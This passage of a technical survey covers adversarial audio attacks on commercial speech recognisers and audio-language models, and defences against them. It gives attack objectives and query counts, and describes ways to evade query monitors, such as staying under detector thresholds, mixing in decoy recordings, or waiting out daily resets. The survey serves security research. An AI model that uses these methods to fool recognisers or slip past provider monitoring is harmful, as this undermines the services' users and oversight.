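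A simpler explanation is that the perturbation begins as actual speech, and some of that speech may remain in the final audio. A good recogniser would then return the target phrase because it can transcribe quiet words behind music, just as ALIF works best on recognisers that can transcribe damaged speech. People could sometimes hear the words too. In a test with 38 people, listeners using headphones reported speech in the background of 46 per cent of ZQ-Attack's examples and identified the command in 23 per cent after a second hearing. Through a laptop's speakers, the figures were 15 and 4 per cent.

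This would also help to explain why ZQ-Attack seems to contradict the 2020 finding by Abdullah and colleagues that speech examples made with gradients almost never transfer. ZQ-Attack succeeded in 81 per cent of cases with one surrogate, 99 per cent with two and 100 per cent with four, so most of the transfer did not depend on using several. Using four surrogates instead of one did make the perturbation quieter, raising the SNR by 5.4 dB.

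Fang and colleagues did not test the starting point on its own. They did not start the attack from silence or random noise, and they do not report how often the quiet speech works on the targets before optimisation. Their only comparison replaced the single volume $\mu$ with one that the attack can optimise, which took longer and gave similar results. A direct test would compare three kinds of audio at the same SNR: quiet speech without optimisation, ZQ-Attack's finished examples, and examples optimised from random noise. If the unoptimised speech transferred almost as well as the finished examples, the attack's success would come from hidden speech rather than from weaknesses that recognisers share.

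The phonetic make-up of a phrase may affect how well it can be hidden. Listeners noticed "open the door" most easily and "send a text" least, and Fang and colleagues suggest that vowels are easier to hear because they carry more energy. However, SNR did not vary with vowel content in any simple way. Across the four services, "take a picture" averaged 26.5 dB, while "turn on airplane mode", which has many vowels and nasals, averaged only 17.1 dB. But in the test with 20 further phrases, the noise for "where is my car", which also consists mostly of vowels and similar sounds, was quieter than the noise for "turn off the fan" on every service.

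### Matching acoustic features without a surrogate

KENKU, an attack by Wu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *KenKu*, does without a surrogate recogniser. It uses mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), an older type of speech feature that compresses the log mel spectrogram into a few numbers describing its overall shape. To hide a phrase in a song $x$, the attacker synthesises the phrase as audio $y$ and minimises

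$$\|\text{MFCC}(x+\delta) - \text{MFCC}(y)\|_2 + \lambda\,\|\delta\|_2.$$

The first term makes the features of the altered song resemble those of the spoken phrase, and the second keeps the perturbation small. Both come from fixed formulas, so generating an example takes about 30 seconds on one graphics card, versus 30 to 60 minutes for the earlier attacks in the same comparison. Unlike ZQ-Attack, KENKU starts its search from the song with a trace of random noise and uses the spoken phrase only as the goal.

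KENKU still needs some queries, because the best value of $\lambda$ depends on the target service. The attacker finds it by binary search between 10 and 100, making examples for a small set of phrases at each value and checking how many work. Narrowing the range to a width of one takes about seven steps, or 70 queries if the attacker tests one example for each of ten phrases at each step. The attacker can then use the same value for any other phrase on that service.

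The non-interactive variant of Occam, which Zheng and colleagues designed for voice assistants, sends no queries while it makes an adversarial example. It optimises the perturbation on Kaldi, an open-source recogniser of the classical design, and adds random variation in each round so that the result depends less on that model. The table compares the three attacks on commercial transcription services.

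| Attack | What the attacker optimises on | Successes | Average SNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-interactive Occam | Kaldi | 12 of 50 | 9.7 dB |
| KENKU, original test | MFCC formula | 50 of 50 | 12.0 dB |
| KENKU, later test | MFCC formula | 27 of 40 | 12.7 dB |
| ZQ-Attack | Four recognisers | 40 of 40 | 21.9 dB |

The first two rows come from Wu and colleagues and the last two from Fang and colleagues, so each team compared its own attack with a competitor's. Non-interactive Occam was also tested outside its intended setting. Fang and colleagues found that it succeeded in 9 of 20 cases on two voice assistants.

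The two teams' listening tests gave very different results for KENKU. In the test by Wu and colleagues, listeners reported background speech in 16 per cent of cases and identified 3 per cent of the commands after two hearings. In the test by Fang and colleagues, the figures were 94 and 64 per cent through a laptop's speakers, although the SNR was slightly higher. The tests used different examples and listeners, and Wu and colleagues recruited theirs online, so those listeners presumably used whatever equipment they had. An SNR of about 12 dB is evidently a poor guide to whether people will notice a hidden phrase.

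One would expect KENKU's objective to produce the audible speech found in the later test. MFCCs are modelled on human hearing, so audio that matches the MFCCs of a spoken phrase should also sound like that phrase to people. *Hearing Without Noticing?* (2026) addresses the same weakness. It criticises earlier black-box attacks for concentrating on the size of the perturbation, and instead chooses music suited to hiding a command and models what listeners pay attention to.

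### Computation in place of queries

ZQ-Attack takes about 10 minutes on one graphics card to generate examples for a phrase. Occam's 30,000 queries take more than eight hours at one query per second, and its examples had an SNR of only 12.5 dB in the tests by Fang and colleagues. ZQ-Attack also avoids sending the provider a long series of nearly identical clips, but the attacker needs enough memory to run several recognisers and cannot adapt the perturbation to the target.

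How much that matters depends on the attacker's goal. An attacker who needs any one of several phrases to work can choose the most promising, but one with a single recording and a single chance depends entirely on the transfer rate. PAT's 9 per cent on Wav2Vec would be of little use to the second attacker, and even ZQ-Attack, which averages 65 per cent, would fail about one time in three.

Changes to the target services add to the uncertainty. KENKU succeeded with all ten phrases on Alibaba's service in the original test but with none in the later one, and Fang and colleagues suspect that Alibaba had updated its recogniser. Their own results for ZQ-Attack date from 2024 or earlier, so they do not show how often its examples would work on services in 2026.

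## Predicted words as a guide, and tests on newer speech models

PAT adds the same prepared noise to every recording, which suits an attacker who does not know what the speaker will say. *Hearing the Unspoken* (Xie, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) presents Semantic Gambit, an attack intended to improve on this by predicting the speaker's words. The attacker records the start of a sentence, and a language model predicts how it will continue. A neural network, the generator, then uses the prediction to shape a noise for the next three seconds of speech.

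The attacker needs the recogniser's gradients to train the generator, which then produces each perturbation in a single pass with no search, so this is not a query-based black-box attack. Like the phonetic attacks, it uses knowledge about language, but about likely words rather than vulnerable sounds.

### What the attacker knows about the recording

The usual categories, such as white-box and decision-based, describe what the attacker knows about the recogniser. Xie and colleagues instead classify attacks by what the attacker knows about the recording $x$, which they write as $H(x)$:

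- With perfect information, $H(x) = x$. The attacker has the complete recording and can refine the perturbation for as long as necessary, as in Occam and PhantomSound. By then the speaker has finished.
- With hidden information, $H(x) = \varnothing$. The attacker prepares one noise for all recordings, as in PAT.
- With partial information, $H(x) = x_p$. The attacker has heard only the opening of the recording, called the prefix.

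Partial information is the usual situation for an attack on live speech. Xie and colleagues assume that the attacker stops hearing the speaker clearly once the noise starts, so listening for longer doesn't help. But the attacker can still compute anything from the prefix, including a guess at the words to come. Semantic Gambit therefore uses

$$H(x) = [\,x_p,\; y_p \oplus y_f\,],$$

where $y_p$ is the transcript of the prefix, $y_f$ is the forecast, and $\oplus$ joins the two texts.

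The forecast adds general knowledge about which words tend to follow which, but no information about this recording beyond what is in the prefix. A generator trained only on audio would have to learn this general knowledge from its training recordings, whereas a language model has already learned it from a vast amount of text.

### From a forecast to a perturbation

The target is a large version of wav2vec 2.0 with a CTC output, which has a WER of about 2 per cent on LibriSpeech. For each recording, the attack has four steps:

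1. The recogniser transcribes the prefix, which lasts one to four seconds.
2. Llama 3 8B, an open language model from Meta, continues the transcript by up to 15 tokens (words or pieces of words). This is about the number in three seconds of LibriSpeech.
3. The generator takes the MFCCs of the prefix and the letters of both texts, and produces three seconds of noise.
4. The attacker scales the noise to an SNR of 20 dB and adds it to the speech after a delay of 0, 0.5 or 1 second.

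Xie and colleagues train the generator by running about 28,500 recordings through the recogniser four times. After each batch, they use the recogniser's gradients to adjust the generator so that the correct transcript becomes less probable. These roughly 114,000 passes rely on full access to the recogniser's weights, so there is no query count to compare with PhantomSound's or Occam's.

The forecast also doesn't include when the speaker will say each word, so even a perfect forecast would not let the generator aim at a particular vowel the way Kenansville's phoneme experiment does.

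### Word errors with and without the text

The best result is a WER of 35.6 per cent, with a one-second prefix and no delay. Xie and colleagues rebuilt an earlier attack on live speech by Chiquier and colleagues for the same recogniser, and it reached 12.2 per cent under those conditions. The table gives averages over the four prefix lengths.

| Attack | What it uses from the recording | WER, no delay | WER, one-second delay |
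|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Universal noise | Nothing | 13.8% | 12.2% |
| Chiquier and colleagues, rebuilt | Prefix audio | 6.1% | 6.4% |
| Semantic Gambit without text | Prefix audio | 15.6% | 14.2% |
| Semantic Gambit | Prefix audio, its transcript and the forecast | 27.9% | 17.0% |
| Semantic Gambit with the real words | Prefix audio, its transcript and the words actually spoken | 17.9% | 18.1% |
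| Projected gradient descent | Complete recording | 14.2% | 12.8% |

White noise at the same level had almost no effect, so loudness alone does not explain the errors. Projected gradient descent refines a perturbation step by step using the recogniser's gradients. Its results are not a true upper limit on what an attacker with perfect information could achieve, although they are meant to be, because such an attacker could at least match Semantic Gambit by running it.

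The column without delay shows results that the full attack could not achieve in practice with this system, because the complete pipeline takes between 0.56 and 0.73 seconds, nearly all of it for the language model. Of the delays tested, only one second leaves enough time. At that delay, adding the text raises the average WER by 2.8 percentage points, compared with 12.3 points without delay. The version without text doesn't wait for a language model, and its generator takes only about three milliseconds. Without delay, it reaches a WER of 15.6 per cent, 1.4 points below the full attack at one second.

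Differences this small may be due to chance. Xie and colleagues trained one generator for each combination of prefix and delay, and the results vary irregularly. The version without text did better with a half-second delay than with none, reaching 17.1 per cent. With a two-second prefix and a one-second delay, an alternative generator design given the same text as Semantic Gambit reached 28.3 per cent, compared with 19.0 for Semantic Gambit. The paper's confidence intervals cover variation between recordings but not between training runs. Longer delays also exclude short recordings from the test, so results at different delays do not cover exactly the same speech.

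The version without text lacks both the forecast and the transcript of the prefix, so it is unknown how much of the gain comes from the forecast. Separating their effects would require testing a version with the transcript alone, and ideally another with an unrelated sentence in place of the forecast.

Existing results give some reason to doubt that the attack benefits from accurate predictions. Without delay, replacing the forecast with the words actually spoken lowered the average WER from 27.9 to 17.9 per cent, which weakened the attack. If accurate predictions helped the generator, the real words should have worked at least as well as the forecast. Xie and colleagues conclude that the attack benefits from text input, and that the text need not match the speech. With a one-second delay, however, the real words did better than the forecast at three of the four prefix lengths.

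The effect of prefix length is also unexpected. Adding text helped most with a one-second prefix, by 20.5 points, even though such a prefix gives a language model only about five tokens of context. With a four-second prefix, the gain was 0.7 points. Language models generally predict better with more context, so if accurate predictions had caused the gain, it should have grown with prefix length. Xie and colleagues suggest that a longer stretch of clean speech makes the recogniser harder to disturb, and that text becomes less useful later in a sentence. They could not separate the two explanations, and the tests with longer prefixes again used longer recordings.

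### Whisper and other recent recognisers

Semantic Gambit had almost no effect on Whisper. When Xie and colleagues tested the noises trained on wav2vec 2.0 on Whisper-small, the WER averaged 4.4 per cent, compared with about 4 per cent on clean speech. In at least half of the recordings, the three altered seconds contained no errors. The same noises raised the WER to 11.3 per cent on HuBERT, which resembles wav2vec 2.0 in design and training. The difference may arise because Whisper's decoder can use the clean speech on both sides of the noise to reconstruct the words.

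*Beyond Waveform Robustness* reports much better transfer in the other direction, from Whisper-small to other recognisers. The attack changes a representation of speech instead of the waveform. A network called WavLM, which has learned from unlabelled speech, turns the recording into a series of features $E(x)$. The attacker adds a perturbation to these features, and a vocoder $V$ turns the result back into sound:

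$$x_{\text{adv}} = V(E(x) + \delta), \qquad \|\delta\| \le 0.1\,\|E(x)\|.$$

The attacker finds $\delta$ in 50 gradient steps on Whisper-small and sends no queries to the target. The WER rose to 53 per cent on Whisper-large, 42 per cent on wav2vec 2.0 and 40 per cent on HuBERT. On Whisper-small itself, the attack reached 75 per cent, slightly below the 79 per cent of a conventional waveform attack. It outperforms the waveform attack when the target is a different recogniser, or when a defence filters the audio before Whisper-small transcribes it. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* attributes the better transfer to the acoustic and phonetic information in the features, which different recognisers share.

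That would be evidence for searching in a phonetic representation, but the vocoder might also explain such a result. It rebuilds the entire recording, so changing the features by 10 per cent can change the sound a lot. This might even turn one phoneme into another for human listeners, in which case a recogniser that transcribes the new sound has made no mistake. A fair comparison with waveform attacks would have to ensure that both leave the original words equally intelligible to people.

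Neither attack uses transcripts to guide a search. GATAS, the search over phoneme weights by Wilbrand Peña and colleagues, does. Its comparison with the same search on the waveform is the closest published test of phonetic guidance on a recent recogniser when the attacker sees only transcripts. The phoneme search needed modestly fewer queries, but the test used Whisper tiny, the smallest Whisper model, and changed the whole search space at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of phonemes. To do that, one could keep the search on the waveform and compare using one noise level per phoneme with using one per equal-length slice of audio.

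Wilbrand Peña and colleagues also tested SMACK, an older attack that uses a different kind of speech knowledge. SMACK changes prosody, the rhythm and melody of speech, and was designed for recognisers such as DeepSpeech 2. On Whisper it changed every transcript, but with much poorer sound quality. A method that suits an older recogniser may therefore still cause errors on a newer one but fail to keep the speech natural.

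### Noise against audio-language models

An audio-language model is a large language model that accepts sound as well as text. An audio encoder turns the recording into features, and the language model uses them to write an answer. The user can ask for a transcript, a summary or a reply, so an attack can make the model less useful without aiming for a particular wrong answer.

Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025), in *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, tested such an attack on Qwen2-Audio, whose encoder comes from Whisper large-v3. The attack is white-box. It looks for one four-second noise that moves the encoder's features $F$ as far as possible from those of the clean speech:

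$$\max_{\delta}\; \|F(x+\delta) - F(x)\|_2 \quad \text{such that} \quad |\delta_i| \le \epsilon \text{ for every sample } i.$$

The loss is computed from the encoder's output, so the attacker does not have to compute gradients through the much larger language model. The features of one recording consist of 750 × 1,280 numbers, and the attack could concentrate on a few that are easy to change. To prevent this, Sadasivan and colleagues ignore a random half of the numbers at every step. They trained the noise on 100 clips from LibriSpeech and tested it on 2,000.

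| Largest change to a sample | Word error rate, random noise | Word error rate, optimised noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 21% | 28% |
| 0.1 | 21% | 55% |

The difference is about eight times its standard error at the higher limit, but only about twice at the lower one. For speech with a typical amplitude of 0.1, evenly distributed random noise at the higher limit has an SNR of about 5 dB, and optimised noise that stays near the limit could be as loud as the speech. Part of the optimised noise's advantage could therefore come from its greater energy.

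The 21 per cent for random noise is not a normal error rate either, since it didn't change when the noise became ten times stronger. Sadasivan and colleagues compare each answer with the model's own answer for the clean recording, and some answers differ only in phrasing. In one example, the clean answer was "Transcript: 'Lectures.'" and the answer with random noise was just "Lectures." The transcript is the same, but the missing first word counts as a 50 per cent error. Running the model twice on clean speech would show how much of the 21 per cent is unrelated to the noise.

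Sadasivan and colleagues also measure success by perplexity, which is high when the model assigns a low probability to the words it produces. At the higher limit, their attack pushed 63 per cent of answers above a threshold that only 1 per cent of clean answers exceed, while random noise pushed 17 per cent above it. But a wrong answer can also have a low perplexity. In *SOUNDBREAK*, Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) found that VideoLLAMA2, a model that answers questions about videos with sound, was almost as confident in the wrong answers their strongest attack produced as in its normal ones. The model's confidence scores correspond to a perplexity of about 1.2 under attack and 1.1 without.

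### A bell as the starting point

Hussain and colleagues also use white-box attacks. They train a ten-second noise on many videos and repeat it for longer ones. Six versions disrupt different parts of the model, and a seventh combines them. Disrupting the audio encoder lowered accuracy on one set of questions from 96 to 11 per cent, and the combined version lowered it to 4 per cent.

Hussain and colleagues tried starting the noise from random values and from a recording of ringing bells. They report that starting from the bells made the final noise sound more natural when played on its own. They expected that random values might need more steps, but give no step counts or success rates for either start.

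The comparison is therefore weak evidence about the effect of starting from speech. Bells contain no phonemes, and a white-box attacker can compute a useful direction from almost any starting point. PhantomSound's attacker sees only transcripts, so they depend much more on the starting audio.

Hussain and colleagues also added the finished noises to LibriSpeech recordings and ran Whisper large-v2, which had not been used in the training, on the results. The table lists the noises from loudest to quietest. The SNR values are corrected for differences in overall volume, and at 0 dB the noise has as much energy as the original sound.

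| What the noise disrupts in VideoLLAMA2 | SNR | Rise in Whisper's word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct answer | −11.5 dB | 97 points |
| All six parts together | −6.2 dB | 49 points |
| Output of the audio encoder | −1.8 dB | 96 points |
| Attention to the video | −1.0 dB | 10 points |
| Pattern of attention | 0.1 dB | 6 points |
| Attention to the audio | 0.3 dB | 5 points |
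| Internal states of the language model | 0.6 dB | 4 points |

Hussain and colleagues' own results contradict their conclusion that speech recognisers respond mainly to the amount of distortion. The noise against the audio encoder is only 0.8 dB louder than the one against attention to the video, but it caused nearly ten times as many additional errors. It also caused about twice as many as the combined noise, which is 4.4 dB louder. The form of a noise evidently affects how many errors Whisper makes, although the experiment doesn't show which features of speech the noise disturbs. All of these noises are also far louder than Semantic Gambit's 20 dB, so they don't show that Whisper is vulnerable to quiet ones.

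### Missing tests with transcripts alone

As of October 2026, a limited search found no study of decision-based attacks on audio-language models that measures the effect of phonetic guidance. The white-box results do not fill this gap, because an attacker with gradients does not need to guess which sound to alter. The 2025 work by Dar and colleagues does not fill it either, because they looked for phonetic patterns in finished attacks on DeepSpeech, a much older recogniser.

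Audio-language models often choose their words partly at random, so the same recording can produce different answers. This would also complicate a search that uses only transcripts, and the published query counts do not account for it. If one answer in ten misled the attacker about whether a perturbation works, a binary search with 15 queries would finish without a mistake only $0.9^{15} \approx 21$ per cent of the time. Sending each recording three times and taking the majority answer would raise this to about 65 per cent, but would take 45 queries. An attacker could avoid the extra queries only by switching off the random choice, where the service allows it, or by ignoring differences in phrasing when comparing answers.

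## Defences against attacks that need few queries

A provider sees every query, so it can watch for an attacker's search and stop it before it produces a working adversarial example. It can also alter each recording before transcribing it, check single recordings for signs of tampering, or train the recogniser on damaged speech. Reducing the number of queries weakens monitoring most directly, because the provider has fewer queries to examine. The effectiveness of the other defences depends more on the type of perturbation.

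### Query monitoring in image recognition

Most research on query monitoring concerns image classifiers. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, introduced a detector that keeps a record of each customer's earlier queries. A neural network $E$ turns every image into a short list of numbers, and its training gives an image and a slightly rotated or brightened copy similar lists. For each new image $x$, the detector finds the 50 most similar stored images and computes their average distance:

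$$\bar d(x) = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=1}^{50} \|E(x) - E(x_i)\|_2.$$

The detector raises an alarm when the average falls below a threshold. The provider can then close the account, and the detector clears the record. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that 0.1 per cent of ordinary images would raise an alarm.

On small images, the Boundary Attack took 14,720 queries on average and raised 288 alarms. An attack that estimates gradients took 325,200 queries and raised 6,377. Both averaged one alarm per 51 queries, the fastest possible rate, because the detector needs 50 stored images before it can check another. An attacker who stops at 50 queries therefore avoids detection. Kenansville stops at 15, and a single run of ALIF at 50 or fewer. Using Kenansville on many different words from one account would not trigger the detector either, since each query would have at most 14 close neighbours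 and the other 36 would raise the average distance.

*Blacklight* (2020) criticises clearing the record because this allows a persistent attacker with several accounts to continue. The Blacklight detector instead cuts each image into pieces, converts them into short codes, and compares these with the codes of all customers' earlier queries. It raises an alarm if any single earlier query has enough matching codes. According to *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023), Blacklight's designers assume that the provider deletes the stored codes about once a day. They estimate that an attacker who waited for each reset would need about three years to complete the fastest successful attack.

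That estimate depends on the number of queries. The table applies both designs to the speech attacks, on the assumption that the designs work as well on audio as on images and that the attacker can submit one version of a recording per day without it matching a stored one.

| Attack | Queries | Most alarms from the 2019 detector | Time at one query per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenansville | 15 | 0 | 15 days |
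| ALIF, one run | 35 | 0 | 5 weeks |
| PhantomSound, untargeted | 300 | 5 | 10 months |
| ALIF, ten runs | 350 | 6 | 1 year |
| PhantomSound, targeted | 1,500 | 29 | 4 years |
| Occam | 30,000 | 588 | 82 years |

An attacker could also work on a hundred recordings side by side, and would have a hundred Kenansville examples after the same 15 days.

Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, need fewer queries to recognise a search. Their detector groups similar images, then follows the probability that the model gives to its answer for the first image in the group. In a search, each query depends on earlier answers, so this probability tends to drift. In a series of stills from a security camera, it varies without a pattern. The detector measures the drift with the Ljung–Box statistic,

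$$Q = n(n+2)\sum_{k=1}^{h}\frac{\hat\rho_k^2}{n-k},$$

where $n$ is the number of queries in the group, $\hat\rho_k$ is the correlation between probabilities $k$ queries apart, and $h$ is the largest gap considered. The provider can run this test even if customers see only the best guess, because the provider's own system has the probabilities.

The detector identified attacks after an average of 20 queries on small images and 45 on larger ones. On the larger images, its false positive rate was 6 per cent, against 42 per cent for Blacklight, which misclassified many camera stills as attacks. But a group must contain at least 15 queries before the test begins, and Kenansville has finished by then. ALIF would probably be easier to detect because its distortion grows with each query, which should steadily lower the probability of the target phrase, and because an average run continues for another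 20 queries after the test can begin.

All of these detectors have been tested against attackers who knew about them, with mixed results. Chen and colleagues disguised each query with brightness changes, rotation and similar alterations, but the gradient-estimating attack still raised at least a hundred alarms on average. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) reports that newer attacks adjust the size and direction of their steps to stay just outside the similarity threshold. Lee and colleagues evaded Blacklight by changing one pixel in each of the pieces it compares. They report that their own detector withstands OARS, an attack that first probes a detector to find how different queries must be to avoid detection.

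### Query monitoring for speech

A detector for speech needs to measure similarity as people hear it. Comparing waveforms sample by sample does not work, because delaying a clip by a few milliseconds changes nearly every sample but not the sound. *Towards the Universal Defense for Query-Based Audio Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Sun and colleagues, 2023, a different team from PhantomSound's) uses audio fingerprints, a technique from music identification. Its detector computes a clip's spectrogram, keeps the strongest peaks, and records their frequencies and times. It compares each new fingerprint with those of the last 75 queries and raises an alarm if the weighted average similarity is too high.

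This measure should work well against Kenansville, since the attack removes the weakest components and leaves the peaks unchanged. PhantomSound also keeps the original recording underneath its fragments. For both attacks, recognising two queries as similar is probably easier than deciding how many similar queries are suspicious. Short commands could still be hard to match, because speech has pauses and gives poorer fingerprints than music.

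Guo, Sun and colleagues tested four attacks:

| Attack | Queries | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| CommanderSong | About 300 | 98% |
| Devil's Whisper | About 150 | 85% |
| Carlini and Wagner | About 1,000 | 83% |
| Qin and colleagues | About 5,000 | 84% |

The detection rate is the number of alarms multiplied by 75 and divided by the number of queries. Devil's Whisper, for instance, raised an average of 1.7 alarms out of a possible two, which gives a rate of 85 per cent. This is the share of possible alarms raised, not the share of attackers caught. Adding faint noise to the queries raised the average rate from 87 to 94 per cent, apparently because the noise fills the silences in speech.

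Devil's Whisper is the only one of the four designed for commercial services. The others are white-box attacks, whose "queries" are gradient steps that a provider never sees. The relevant evidence is therefore one attack with about 150 queries. PhantomSound's 300 queries would fill the memory four times, so they could plausibly trigger an alarm. Kenansville uses 15 queries and ALIF uses 35, both well below the 75 that Guo, Sun and colleagues consider the shortest reliable sequence.

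A provider could shorten the memory, but innocent customers also send the same audio more than once. A developer reruns a test file, an app resubmits a recording after a lost connection, and every call to a company begins with the same recorded greeting. Even at the 0.1 per cent false-alarm rate used to set the threshold, a service with a million queries a day would have a thousand false alarms.

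Guo, Sun and colleagues also tested attackers who knew of the detector. Adding enough noise to spoil the fingerprints of music made the attacks fail. Including unrelated recordings among their queries worked much better. When these made up half of the queries, the detection rate for Devil's Whisper fell from 85 to 33 per cent. At 60 per cent, it fell to zero, and the rates for the other three attacks were 5 per cent or lower.

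The paper argues that so many extra queries would make an attack too expensive, but the added cost depends on how many real queries the attack needs. If 60 per cent of queries are fake, each real query requires one and a half fake ones. At 0.4 cents per query, the higher of the two published estimates, that adds $180 to an Occam attack and $1.80 to an untargeted PhantomSound attack. A short search is therefore both harder to notice and cheaper to hide. Monitoring cannot detect the creation of a ZQ-Attack example, because the search described in *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* runs entirely on local models.

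### Changing the audio before transcription

A provider can also process every recording before recognition to try to destroy a delicate perturbation. Guo and colleagues tested this on 1,190 PhantomSound examples that all worked before processing. Downsampling from 16 to 8 kHz lowered the success rate to 92 per cent on Microsoft's service, 88 on Amazon's, 71 on IBM's and 63 on Google's. Downsampling to 4 kHz lowered it to about 40 per cent on IBM's and Amazon's services, while Google's does not accept audio sampled at that rate. A filter that weakens frequencies above 4 kHz made almost no difference.

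The different results for the filter and the 8 kHz test are odd, because sampling at 8 kHz also removes frequencies above 4 kHz. However, the filter is gradual and reduces a 5 kHz tone by only about 12 dB, so a recogniser that uses the logarithm of each band's energy could still detect it. Some services may also use a different model for 8 kHz audio, such as one for telephone calls. The result would then show that the attack transfers imperfectly between models, not that resampling damaged the perturbation.

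Quantisation, which rounds each sample to a multiple of a fixed number, reduced PhantomSound's success rate only on IBM's service, where it fell to 73, 61 and 47 per cent with multiples of 256, 512 and 1,024. The other services were probably unaffected because PhantomSound's perturbations are loud relative to the rounding error. In a one-second clip, the perturbation that two volunteers did not notice has a typical amplitude of 0.025, while rounding introduces an error of about 0.002 with multiples of 256 and about 0.009 with multiples of 1,024.

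Guo and colleagues do not say whether these examples were targeted or untargeted. If they were untargeted, the attack's success rates would include mistakes caused by downsampling. The defence tests also include no clean recordings, so we don't know how much the defences worsen recognition of ordinary customers' speech.

ALIF was more fragile. Cheng and colleagues found that 17 of 44 working examples still worked at 12 kHz and 9 at 8 kHz. The recogniser had to return the exact target phrase, and ALIF tends to keep the most distorted audio that still works, so a little extra damage can break an example. The pattern did not hold on every service. On Amazon's, three of 12 examples still worked at 8 kHz but only one at 12 kHz.

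Both teams applied the defence to examples made without it, so neither test involved an attacker who knew of it. A permanent defence would also process the attacker's queries. If $T$ is the processing, the attacker receives $f(T(x))$ instead of $f(x)$, and a search that uses only transcripts adapts to $T$ even if the attacker doesn't know what $T$ is. The tests therefore show how well old examples survive a new defence, but not how many queries it would take to make new ones.

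Abdullah and colleagues ran a similar check by sending Kenansville recordings through a mobile phone network, which compresses speech. Only DeepSpeech and Wit consistently recovered from the Fourier version of the attack. Compression discards information, so one would not expect it to restore the components that Kenansville removed.

Purification with a generative model could in principle restore them. Such a model learns what clean speech is like and rebuilds each recording accordingly. Guo, Sun and colleagues mention an earlier proposal to rebuild the waveform with a vocoder. A diffusion model does this by first adding random noise $\epsilon$ to the recording,

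$$x' = \sqrt{a}\,x + \sqrt{1-a}\,\epsilon,$$

and then removing noise in small steps. The value of $a$, between 0 and 1, determines how much of the recording remains. It has to be low enough for the noise to drown the perturbation, but high enough for the words to survive.

This method is poorly suited to phonetic attacks. PhantomSound's perturbation contains real speech, so a model of clean speech is unlikely to remove it, and noise loud enough to mask it would also mask quiet consonants. ALIF's audio is a distorted command, so repairing it would make the command easier to recognise. Kenansville looks like the best candidate, because the model could use learned speech patterns to fill in the missing components.

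These are predictions, since a limited search in October 2026 found no test of generative purification against any of the three attacks. The closest recent result is in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, whose vocoder-based attack outperformed a conventional one when a defence filtered the audio. An attack that already produces speech-like sound may therefore leave a purifier little to correct.

### Checking whether the halves of a recording agree

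In the temporal-dependency test, which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2018, the provider transcribes the whole recording and, separately, its first half, then checks whether the second transcript matches the beginning of the first. With normal speech, the two should largely agree. An adversarial example that forces a chosen sentence often depends on the recogniser processing the whole perturbation, so the first half alone can fail to produce the beginning of that sentence.

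Detectors of this kind give each recording a score, here the word error rate between its two transcripts. The usual measure of their performance is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random adversarial recording scores higher than a random clean one, with ties counting as half. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Yang and colleagues reported 0.936 for the attacks they tested.

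Abdullah and colleagues ran the test on Google's service with 266 Kenansville recordings and 534 clean ones, and obtained an AUC of 0.527. They excluded the fifth of the altered recordings for which the service returned no text, because two empty transcripts match perfectly and the test would have treated those recordings as clean. With about 213 altered recordings left, the standard error is roughly 0.02, so the result is consistent with guessing. A provider could catch the excluded recordings more simply by checking for clear speech that produces no transcript, but the attacker could avoid this check by removing fewer components.

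Kenansville probably passes the test because it damages the sound throughout the recording and does not force a chosen transcription. A word that the recogniser gets wrong in the full recording is likely to be wrong when it transcribes only half. Abdullah and colleagues assumed that the attacker did not know of the test, but an attacker who knew of it would hardly need to change anything.

By the same reasoning, the test would probably do poorly against the other phonetic attacks. ALIF's transcript matches the words in its audio, and each of PhantomSound's fragments mainly affects the sounds around it. Many of PhantomSound's commands are also single words, which leave little to compare after a cut.

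### Training on damaged speech

Adversarial training shows the model attacked recordings together with their correct transcripts. In its general form, it looks for model weights $w$ that minimise the loss $\ell$ under the worst perturbation within some set $S$:

$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} \ell\big(f_w(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big].$$

Abdullah and colleagues tested a simpler version. They filtered the training recordings, removing every frequency component weaker than a fixed percentage of the strongest one, then trained small models to recognise ten keywords. The table gives the accuracy on clean speech.

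| Removal threshold in training | Accuracy on clean speech |
|---|---|
| No removal | 85.0% |
| 2% | 78.6% |
| 4% | 70.2% |
| 8% | 57.2% |
| 16% | 47.4% |
| 32% | 37.8% |

Adversarial training made the models less sensitive to the Kenansville attack, but even the mildest version raised the error rate on clean speech from 15 to 21 per cent. Abdullah and colleagues call the experiment preliminary and warn against drawing general conclusions. They used the same kind of attack for training and testing, so the results do not show whether the defence works against an attacker who changes the method in response.

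This drawback may be smaller for a large recogniser, because it has more capacity to learn from both clean and damaged speech. In the same paper, Google's model for phone calls withstood Kenansville better than its standard model did, and Abdullah and colleagues suggest that training on noisy calls is a basic form of adversarial training. In later tests by Olivier and Raj, wav2vec 2.0 resisted all but clearly audible versions of the attack, which also suggests that broad training can provide some of this protection.

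### Adding random noise to each query

Randomised smoothing needs no attacked recordings. The provider transcribes many copies of a recording, each with different random noise, and returns the most common result. For a classifier, this comes with a guarantee. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the most common answer has probability $p_A$ and the runner-up $p_B$, then no perturbation with an L2 norm below

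$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can change the answer, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The guarantee also covers attackers who know of the defence.

However, the guarantee is far too small to cover audible changes to speech. With $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, $R$ is about $1.28\,\sigma$. If the speech has a typical amplitude of 0.1, noise 20 dB below it has $\sigma = 0.01$, so the guarantee covers perturbations with an L2 norm of up to 0.013. A Kenansville perturbation at 20 dB in a one-second clip has a norm of 1.26, about a hundred times larger. Covering it would require noise with about ten times the amplitude of the speech.

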